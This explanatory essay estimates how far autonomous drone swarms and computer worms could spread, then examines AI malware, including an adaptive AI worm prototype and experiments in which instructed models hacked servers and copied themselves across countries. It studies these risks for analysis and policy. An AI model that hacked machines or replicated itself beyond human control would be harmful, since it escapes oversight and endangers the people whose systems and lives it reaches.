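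Maas and colleagues examined whether swarms could cause a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years, which is far short of extinction. They concluded in 2023 that even this was unlikely in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions changed. Their reasons were that states already had weapons at least as destructive and that the supply of drones looked too small. A 2019 forecast they cite put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade.

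### Drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has overtaken that forecast. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. These are small aircraft, most with four rotors, that a pilot steers through a video headset and crashes into a target. Russia said it made about 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024.

A typical first-person-view drone costs $400 to $500, carries a kilogram or two of explosive and flies 10 to 20 kilometres on a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming, bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes contribute. Even a hit doesn't always kill anyone. The Russian and Ukrainian armies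 use millions of drones a year, while estimates of the dead on both sides, from all weapons over several years, are in the hundreds of thousands. That is far fewer than one death per drone, though many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and equipment.

The production figures weaken Maas and colleagues' conclusion. If someone had used 4.5 million drones only against unprotected civilians, and 30 per cent of them had each killed one person, 1.35 million people would have died. That would exceed their threshold if the attacks were spread over several regions, but it is only about one in 6,000 people worldwide.

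It is harder to establish how many of these drones are autonomous. In most, a pilot picks the target. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the end of a flight, so manufacturers have added software that keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already selected. This software does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. However, Ukrainian military intelligence says one Russian model, the V2U, can search for and select targets without a pilot.

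An older example is Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts for radar transmitters. A 2021 UN report also suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. But as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. An army can switch a drone between modes, and the wreckage seldom shows which mode it was in.

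*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (Choussat, 2026) argues that little stands in the way of drones designed for mass killing, because a machine needs far less skill to attack civilians indiscriminately than to pick out protected targets on a battlefield. Fist-sized aircraft and software that tracks people already exist. A reader's reply objects that anyone who wanted to kill a crowd would find a rifle or a truck easier, and that drones are better suited to assassination. That may be true of a lone attacker, but it doesn't answer the claim about scale, because one person could use many drones at once but not many trucks.

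### Ten million drones

If someone released ten million autonomous drones, a little over twice as many drones as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, and each killed one person, ten million people would die. This would be among the worst massacres in history. It would kill 0.12 per cent of humanity and leave about 8.19 billion people alive.

The table varies the number of drones and the share that kill someone. Thirty per cent is the middle of the range that Watling and Reynolds give for drones reaching their targets, so it is a high estimate for the share that kill. Ten per cent allows for people who hide. The last column shows how long production would take at 4.5 million drones a year.

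| Drones | Deaths if all kill | Deaths if 30% kill | Deaths if 10% kill | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million (0.12%) | 3 million (0.04%) | 1 million (0.01%) | 2 |
| 100 million | 100 million (1.2%) | 30 million (0.4%) | 10 million (0.12%) | 22 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion (12%) | 300 million (3.7%) | 100 million (1.2%) | 220 |
| 10 billion | Everyone | 3 billion (37%) | 1 billion (12%) | 2,200 |

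At a success rate of 30 per cent, killing all 8.2 billion people would take about 27 billion drones, or 6,000 years of production. An attacker who used the drones as they were made would never finish, because around 130 million babies are born each year, nearly 30 for every drone that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

Even the figure of 27 billion assumes that the swarm sends drones only to people who are still alive. Suppose instead that each person is assigned a fixed number of drones in advance, and each drone independently has a 30 per cent chance of killing its target. After one drone each, 70 per cent of people would be expected to survive, and after two, 49 per cent. Bringing the expected number of survivors below 1,000 would take 45 drones per person, or about 370 billion in total, nearly 14 times as many as a swarm that tracks its targets would need.

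Money would limit such an attack less than production would. At Aguirre's $400 per death, killing everyone would cost about $3.3 trillion, somewhat more than the world's entire military spending in 2024. With a $450 drone, a 30 per cent success rate and the same doubling of the cost for delivery, it would cost about $25 trillion, or nine years of that spending. An alliance of governments could pay this, but most of its own members would be among the people killed.

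Drone prices may fall. The most detailed model of the problem is Turchin's 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* He first calculates that one $30 camera drone for each of 10 billion people would cost $300 billion, which he judges to be beyond even a superpower. He then estimates that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the unit cost sevenfold, to little more than a dollar, so a superpower could afford tens of billions of them.

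The drone market has not grown as Turchin expected. He cites a projection of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, but Maas and colleagues quote an estimate of about 5 million sold in 2020. Military drones that carry a useful warhead still cost hundreds of dollars, though they are much heavier than the 100-gram weapon he has in mind.

### The people a swarm would miss

A single success rate for the whole world also hides the difficulty of finding people, because the rate would be high in a crowded square and close to zero on a remote island. Turchin reduces a killer swarm's program to a few lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. He uses this to show that a machine doesn't need superintelligence to kill everyone once a robot army exists. The program is short, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

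An attacker would first have to get the drones within range of everyone. A billion drones of 100 grams weigh 100,000 tonnes, which a large cargo ship could carry, but distributing them on land would be harder. Turchin's small drones fly for about 10 minutes and cover one or two kilometres. Even with a range of 15 kilometres, each launch site would cover only about 700 square kilometres, so it would take at least 190,000 sites to cover all the land outside Antarctica. An attacker who started with cities could reach a great many people from a few sites, but each further site in desert, tundra or rainforest would reach fewer people.

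Drones that recharge can travel farther, but more slowly. Turchin estimates that drones with solar cells would spend most of their time resting and travel perhaps 10 kilometres a day. They might roam a continent for years but couldn't cross an ocean. Small combustion engines might give drones a range of 1,000 kilometres, but they would need fuel, and some islands would still be out of reach.

Once a drone arrives, it has to find someone. It can't see through a roof or a forest canopy. It could land and wait, but each day outdoors exposes it to rain, dust and people who could smash it. Breaking into a building uses up energy and perhaps the explosive, so an attacker would need several drones for each house, including the empty ones.

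Turchin is more pessimistic than Scharre about defences. He argues that nets don't stop a drone that can shoot, swarms can make holes in barriers, and most people couldn't stay in a basement for more than a few days. He thinks only a few thousand people would have really good protection. He allows hundreds of drones for every person in a bunker or on a warship, and calculates that about a billion would be enough to kill them all, a small addition to a swarm of tens of billions.

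The best evidence of how civilians respond to drone attacks comes from Kherson, a Ukrainian city within easy range of Russian drone crews across the river Dnipro. Since mid-2024, these crews have deliberately hunted people in the streets. A UN commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that they had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city. Many residents left, but tens of thousands stayed. Those who stayed went out less, travelled in bad weather, and put up nets over roads. The crews had a limited supply of drones and were not trying to kill everyone, so we can't tell from Kherson what a billion drones would do. Residents changed their routines quickly, but they had outside help, which people under a worldwide attack would not have.

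An attacking swarm would eventually run out of working drones. Drones that explode can be used only once, and the rest need batteries, rotors and repairs from the people the attack is killing.

Turchin concludes that extinction by drones alone is possible but unlikely. He estimates the probability at around 1 per cent but does not derive the figure. He thinks it would require a long delay in the arrival of more capable AI, enormous drone stockpiles and an accidental order to attack all humans. He considers it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

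### Factories without people, and other payloads

A swarm that could replace its losses would not face the same limits. Getting from 10 million drones to 27 billion takes between 11 and 12 doublings, so factories that doubled their output every year would get there in about 12 years. To keep going after an attack began, the factories would have to run without human workers.

That requires far more than a robotic assembly line. The system would have to mine lithium and copper, refine them, make magnets and computer chips, generate electricity, move all of it between continents, and keep working when a mine floods or survivors blow up a bridge. Machines already do parts of this work, but a system that did all of it would need general intelligence, making it the opposite of the simple machine in the capacity argument. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots building robots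 and launching them was not a near-term prospect. Given how fast AI has improved, he may prove too cautious about the timing, but faster progress would only make the builder more capable.

Alternatively, each drone could kill more people by carrying something deadlier than a small explosive. Kallenborn and a co-author have suggested that swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and Maas and colleagues regard this as one of the less explored risks. They also note that the payload then becomes the limiting factor. An attacker who wants to poison everyone with a chemical needs enough of it for every place where people live, and still has to find those places.

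Miniature drones loaded with toxin might get round this, but the main obstacle is that nobody has built one. Turchin cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that 50 billion microdrones, carrying enough botulinum toxin to kill humanity, would fit in one suitcase. At the 200 micrograms per drone that Turchin gives, they would weigh 10 tonnes. The RoboBee, an insect-like flying robot that he also describes, weighs 80 milligrams, 400 times as much as one of these drones, and couldn't carry its own battery or computer when he wrote.

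If drones carried a contagious disease or nuclear warheads, whether they could kill everyone would depend on the disease or the arsenal rather than on the swarm. If an infection spread from person to person and killed nearly everyone, a few infected travellers could start it, and drones would be useful mainly for reaching communities that had shut themselves off. Delivering nuclear warheads by drone would not increase the number of warheads or the soot from burning cities.

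### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible new instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

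The conference instead gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A majority of countries favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 countries had supported at the UN the month before.

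The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. A government bent on killing everyone would ignore such a treaty, but the treaty could keep stockpiles small, which would limit how many weapons an accident, a hacker or a mistaken order could set off.

Russell has long made a similar argument. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that the obstacle to lethal swarms was mass production, not building a working prototype. No agency could catch everyone who built a few drones, but a ban would stop companies from producing swarms openly, and inspectors could look for secret factories, much as they do for chemical weapons. This argument was more convincing before the war in Ukraine. Factories now make millions of piloted drones that such a ban would leave legal, and new software could make many of them autonomous if they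 carry a suitable camera and processor. Inspectors would have to find out what software each drone could run, as well as count the drones.

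## How far and how fast can a computer worm spread?

Factories limit the size of a drone swarm, but a worm can use every computer it enters to make more copies of itself. A copy running on one computer looks for another it can reach, gets in through a flaw in the software and installs a second copy there. Both copies then do the same. A worm can spread very well without a payload, which is whatever else it does to a computer, such as deleting files. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, treats spreading and payload separately.

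### The spread equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied an old equation from the study of epidemics to worms that pick their targets at random:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and t is time. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds and infects per minute or hour at the start of the outbreak. More infected machines find more targets, so the rate of spread rises with i. But a growing share of the vulnerable machines they find already have the worm, and only a fraction, 1 − i, can be newly infected.

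The solution is i = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − T))), where T is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Its graph is an S-shaped curve. At first 1 − i is close to 1, so the number of infections doubles about every 0.69/β. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, then flattens as uninfected machines run out. Going from 10 per cent to 90 per cent infected takes about 6.3 of these doubling times, whether there are a thousand vulnerable machines or ten million.

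A worm's contact rate depends on how many addresses each copy tries per second and how many of those belong to vulnerable machines. If twice as many machines share a flaw, the worm has twice as many targets and finds them twice as fast.

The equation assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak. With repairs, the outbreak shrinks only if the average machine stays infected for less than 1/β, because each copy then infects fewer than one new machine, on average, before somebody removes it.

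Staniford and colleagues tested the equation on Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001. A contact rate of 1.8 per hour matched the traffic at one monitoring site fairly well. At that rate, infections double every 23 minutes. To make the outbreak shrink, people would have had to fix each infected server within about 33 minutes.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading through Microsoft database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm. Slammer was faster mainly because it was tiny and sent out copies of itself without waiting for replies from the computers it targeted.

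The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum. One infected machine becomes 75,000 after just over 16 doublings, which takes about 2 minutes 18 seconds. The doubling time implies a contact rate of about 4.9 per minute. Moore and colleagues give 7, which is 60 seconds divided by the doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but this leaves out the new copies that start spreading in between. The table compares unlimited doubling with the S-curve for 75,000 vulnerable machines.

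| Time since release | Infected, if doubling never slows | Infected, on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

If Slammer's spread had followed the S-curve, it would have infected 90 per cent of vulnerable machines after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. Moore and colleagues report only that it passed 90 per cent within 10 minutes. They can't tell exactly how its growth slowed, partly because their best monitoring station failed temporarily about 2 minutes 40 seconds into the outbreak.

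Most of the delay came from congestion. Early in the outbreak, each copy tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million a second, but the measured peak, about three minutes in, was 55 million. The copies were competing for the same bandwidth, and some networks shut down under the load.

Within an hour many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. To shrink the outbreak, they would have had to fix each infected machine within about 12 seconds. Microsoft had released a patch to correct the software about six months earlier, and anyone who had installed it was safe.

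### What stopped the main outbreaks

Counts of infected machines are rough, especially for Morris and Conficker.

| Worm | Reach | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About 6,000 computers | Programmers took it apart and circulated fixes, and some sites disconnected |
| Code Red (2001) | More than 359,000 on 19 July | It ran short of targets, then a built-in timer switched it off |
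| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | It ran out of targets, and operators then blocked its traffic |
| Conficker (2008) | Several million, or up to 15 million by some estimates | Companies took over the web addresses it used to receive orders |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 in about 150 countries | A researcher registered a web address that acted as an off switch |
| NotPetya (2017) | No reliable total, but about 45,000 PCs at one company | It spread mainly inside connected company networks |

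Several of Code Red's limits came from how its author wrote it. In the first version, a programming error made every copy try the same sequence of addresses, so it infected few machines. The corrected version was meant to overwhelm the White House website with traffic from infected computers, but Science News reports that the attack failed. The worm's timer stopped it at midnight, but computers with wrong clocks kept it going, and it spread again on 1 August. The contact rate was then only about 0.7 per hour, and Staniford and colleagues infer from this that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in 11 days.

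WannaCry's code included an off switch, and NotPetya's author did not design it to search the whole internet. Another author could leave out the switch or widen the search, so the way these two worms stopped is weak evidence that the next one would stop as early. Patches and a shortage of targets are more reliable limits because they don't depend on the attacker's mistakes.

Stopping a worm also doesn't always remove it. Conficker stayed on many computers for years after its operators lost most of their control over it. In 2019 French police took over the control servers of Retadup, a worm that spread on USB sticks, and ordered it to delete itself, which cleaned more than 850,000 devices. Copies survived on old sticks and on computers without an internet connection. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), someone registered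 the old control addresses again in 2024, and the security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 attempted Retadup attacks between January and September 2026.

### Worms in software packages

The newest worms can spread through shared software packages, without having to guess addresses. Programmers build much of their software from these ready-made packages, which they download from public collections such as npm, the largest for the language JavaScript. A worm called Shai-Hulud steals passwords and access keys from a programmer's computer and uses them to publish infected versions of that programmer's packages. Other programmers' computers download the new versions, often automatically, and the worm repeats the process there.

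The first wave compromised over 500 npm packages in September 2025, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. A second wave in November compromised almost 500, according to NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025).

Later waves were faster. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in an hour on 19 May 2026. On 4 August, a variant called ChainDrop infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours, according to the security company StepSecurity (2026). CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted more than 1,300 versions and said the packages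 had a combined 2 billion downloads a month. By October, Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) was describing such worms as ordinary.

The 2 billion downloads are the packages' normal monthly total, not a count of infected computers. One computer may download the same package many times, and most downloads in a month happen outside the few hours when an infected version is available. TechRadar notes that nobody knows how many computers the May wave infected.

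A worm can spread quickly through a central collection of packages, but the collection's operator can also cut it off. When researchers found a similar worm in at least 19 packages in February 2026, npm removed them, GitHub took down related pages, and the network company Cloudflare disabled some of the attackers' equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. The operators of npm have since added malware scanning, but Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that four releases containing a known version of the worm got past it in September.

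### The fastest worm on paper

A year before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues simulated how quickly worms could spread among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that searched for targets ten times as fast as one resembling Code Red infected nearly all of them in under an hour. When the worm also started with a list of 10,000 targets and its copies avoided searching the same places, it took roughly 15 minutes. They called this a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone being famous for 15 minutes.

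Researchers' worst case for speed was a "flash worm", which would start with a nearly complete list of likely targets. Each copy would infect, say, ten more machines and give each of them part of the list to continue the attack. At that rate, the worm could reach 10 million machines in seven generations. The researchers estimated that about 3 million of the 12.6 million web servers then online might share a newly found flaw, and that a flash worm could infect almost all of these in under 30 seconds.

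Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, simulated a version of the Slammer worm that started with a complete list of targets. They found that it could infect 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, pointed out that this result depends on finding and using machines with very fast connections. He also calculated that better timing could make the worm two to five times faster.

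These are all calculations or simulations. When Staniford presented the 30-second claim on a security mailing list in August 2001, Zalewski (2001), in *Re: Flash Worms*, objected that the internet is not a network of identical machines joined by links that never fail. In a passage that Staniford (2001) quoted in his reply, Zalewski added that firewalls and differences in system configuration greatly reduce the number of machines a worm can attack automatically. The simulator in the 2002 paper did assume that every machine could reach every other.

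Slammer partly supported both sides. Zalewski had doubted even the 15-minute scenario, but Slammer infected most of its targets faster than that without a prepared list of targets. Staniford told IT World Canada that Slammer "pretty much achieved" the speed of a Warhol worm. But it also congested the network it spread over, much as Zalewski's objection would suggest. Half a second therefore looks like a limit under ideal conditions rather than a forecast.

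The extra speed has limited benefit, because ten minutes is already too short for people to respond, and a flash worm can't infect patched or disconnected machines any more than a slower one can. The worm with the largest reach in the 2002 paper is a slow one. It would spread only when an infected machine was already exchanging data with another, so its traffic would look normal. Staniford and colleagues argued that such a worm could take control of 10 million machines through the file-sharing networks of the time, perhaps without anyone noticing.

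### What limits the reach

A worm can infect only machines with a flaw it can use, usually a small part of the total. Staniford and colleagues counted some 3 million web servers running the Microsoft program that Code Red attacked, about a quarter of the servers in their count. Yet Code Red had infected only about 359,000 machines when it had nearly run out of targets. Presumably many of the others had the patch, sat behind a firewall, or had the vulnerable feature switched off.

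Phones, office computers, routers and factory controllers run different software, so a single flaw rarely affects all of them. This variety protects less well against fast worms. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Experts had previously thought a population that small was fairly safe.

A worm can also combine several ways of spreading. Nimda, in September 2001, used at least five, including email, shared folders and infected web pages, which helped it get behind firewalls. Each added method needs another flaw or trick that works. AI may make these easier to find, but each method will still fail on machines that are patched against it or that it can't reach.

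The internet has become harder to search at random since 2003. Most home computers now sit behind a router that ignores uninvited traffic. The older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines Slammer found one in roughly every 57,000 attempts. The newer system, IPv6, has about 3.4 × 10^38 addresses, and a worm guessing at random would almost never find a machine. Today's worms therefore tend to spread through existing connections, such as shared passwords, company networks or software packages.

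Some machines have no network connection. A worm can still reach them on a USB stick, as Stuxnet probably did at the Iranian uranium plant, but someone has to carry the stick to them. This makes the worm spread much more slowly, and people may find it elsewhere before it reaches these machines.

### How shared software raises the limit

These limits are weaker when much of the world uses the same program. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that at least one of the flaws affected every version of PHP from the previous ten years.

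Patching was slow. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week later, 32.5 million PHP services were still running a vulnerable version and only 11.2 million had a fixed one. The version of another 60 million was unknown. These figures come from Censys, a company that scans the internet, and are imprecise because some operating systems install the fix without changing the version number. If each of the 32.5 million had its own address, a worm guessing addresses at random in the old addressing system would find one about every 130 attempts, over 400 times as often as Slammer found a target.

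Attackers had tried to exploit the flaws millions of times by 22 October, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026), and the security company Sophos blocked one attempt to install a variant of Mirai, malware that hijacks devices and uses them to attack others. But Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks by 30 October.

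One obstacle was that an attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server, although many servers ran the same one, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Large providers also helped. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began filtering out attacks on the day of the announcement, including attacks on servers whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

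Concentration can also help an attacker, because many websites may rely on one supplier. On 16 November 2026, a hacker used a flaw at Optimizely, whose software lets websites test different versions of a page, to put malicious code on at least 178 popular websites. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* that the attack lasted about 16 hours. Trapnell (2026) notes in *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month* that it affected websites in dozens of countries. Optimizely's own system delivered the code, so the hacker did not need a worm to spread it.

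A worm that took over a central software supplier could infect more machines in an hour than most worms in the table ever did. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was available for less than 90 minutes, and nobody had to search for targets. Even so, Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

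### Share of what?

Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the machines vulnerable to it, but the 75,000 it infected were only about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 170 million computers then connected to the internet. The equation doesn't show this difference, because i reaches 1 when every vulnerable machine is infected, even if nearly all the world's computers were never at risk.

Morris, the oldest worm in the table, infected the largest share of all machines. It reached perhaps 10 per cent of the internet in 1988, when the network had only about 60,000 computers and many of them ran similar software. Code Red infected about 0.3 per cent of connected machines. Even if the estimate of 15 million infections is right, Conficker reached only about 1.5 per cent of the billion or so PCs in use in 2008. No known worm since Morris has come near its share, though shared suppliers could reverse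 this trend.

Neither percentage measures harm to people, which depends on the payload and on what the infected machines do. Slammer had no payload, though a slightly larger version could have erased hard drives, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver told the San Diego Supercomputer Center. It still put cash machines out of order and led airlines to cancel flights, just by clogging networks. Conficker infected perhaps a hundred times as many computers, but its operators did little with them.

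## Does artificial intelligence remove the limits on malware?

Worms such as Slammer and WannaCry could exploit only the flaws their programmers had chosen. A worm that could work out a new attack for each machine would have many more targets.

If a worm could find software flaws for itself, patching one flaw would still leave it others to try. If it could write code, the same worm could attack office computers, cameras and factory controllers, and could correct programming errors like the one that crippled the first version of Code Red. If it could deceive people, it could obtain passwords or persuade someone to carry it to a machine with no network connection. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread through an email that posed as a love letter. Companies could block its first version because the subject line was always the same, but a language model could write a different message for each victim.

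### What the malware needs from a model

"AI malware" can mean malware that someone wrote with a model's help, malware that consults a model while it runs, or an AI agent that copies itself along with its own model.

Once released, AI-written malware works like any other malware. It doesn't need an AI model, so it can run on any machine with the right flaw, and closing the author's AI account won't stop it. But it can't adapt, so patching the flaw still works. AI mainly increases the number of people who can write an effective worm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

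Some malware sends questions to an AI model and acts on the answers. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one example, LameHug, which used a model hosted online to write the commands it ran on infected computers. LameHug stole files and did not copy itself. Such malware can take up little space on the victim's machine, but it depends on the model service. If the company running the service closes an account, every copy using it loses access to the model at once. An attacker can open new accounts, steal other customers' access keys or run a model on a private server, though defenders can block a server once they find it.

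A self-carrying agent brings its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so no company can cut it off. But the weights make it very large. One model in a recent experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the 376-byte Slammer worm. The agent also needs a computer with enough memory to hold the model and a powerful graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once.

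### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines the last two designs. Copies on machines with a suitable GPU run the model and answer queries from copies on weaker machines. The model, a publicly available one from 2025, fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers released the worm in a sealed-off network of 33 simulated computers, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as cameras. The worm collected information about each target's software, tried to exploit a likely flaw and changed its approach if that failed. In 15 runs of seven days each, it took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The paper also puts the share of the network exploited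 at 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent.

Individual attacks often failed. The worm identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts but took control in only 44 per cent, usually because the model had written faulty code. It spread anyway because other copies tried the same machine again. Once in control, it copied itself 88 per cent of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written because the model kept making mistakes at this step.

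Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could therefore add new attacks without waiting for its author to write them, which no worm in the previous section could do. The experiment doesn't show that the worm could discover an unknown flaw, because all three were already public. A patch installed in time would still have protected a machine with no other weakness.

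The conditions favoured the worm because every machine had at least one planted flaw and was reachable from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The result is good evidence that a small model can exploit many kinds of weakness, but it provides little evidence about how often the worm would find one in a well-maintained network.

The worm was also slow. It needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Growth was roughly linear at first, so new copies did not speed up the outbreak as the spread equation would predict, although 33 machines are too few to show how a large outbreak would develop. The worm might have spread even more slowly without the GPUs that the researchers provided for all copies to share in the main runs. In a separate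 test, it set up its model on a newly captured GPU in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

### Can a model copy itself?

AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills include obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent.

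AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, for example, would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computers but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. AISI also found no evidence that models try to copy themselves spontaneously.

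In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a server and install a working model there. They counted a success only if the new copy answered questions. Outsiders can't download the weights of Claude or GPT models, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a publicly available Chinese model, while the Qwen models copied themselves.

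| Model doing the hacking | What it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
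| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for the Qwen models, because anyone who has the weights can train them not to refuse. For GPT-5.4, which is available only through OpenAI's service, refusals are an obstacle, and including them cuts the success rate by more than half.

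In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. If each hop had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed about one time in 27, so a single chain shows that this can happen but not that it happens reliably.

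An outbreak doesn't need a high success rate if copies can keep trying. In the third hop of a separate series, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce another. If each attempt took an hour, that would take 17 hours, compared with the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for organisations to detect an intruder. But a worldwide outbreak would have many victims, and the first to notice could warn the rest.

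The larger difficulty is finding enough targets. The servers in these tests each had one easy flaw, no extra defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The instruction also specified which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding reachable servers with a suitable GPU and a flaw the model can exploit. They did not test whether an agent could find such servers.

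### Too few suitable machines

Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for the prototype's model. At eight GPUs per server, a common arrangement, that makes about 2 to 2.5 million servers. By comparison, more than a billion PCs are in use. If the number of copies doubled every hour and no attack failed, an agent could spread to 2 million servers in about 21 hours. The number of suitable machines and the success rate of its attacks therefore limit its spread more than its copying speed does.

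A few large companies own many of these servers and can isolate them or turn them off. This concentration also helps attackers, since a flaw in one company's management software might expose a great many servers at once.

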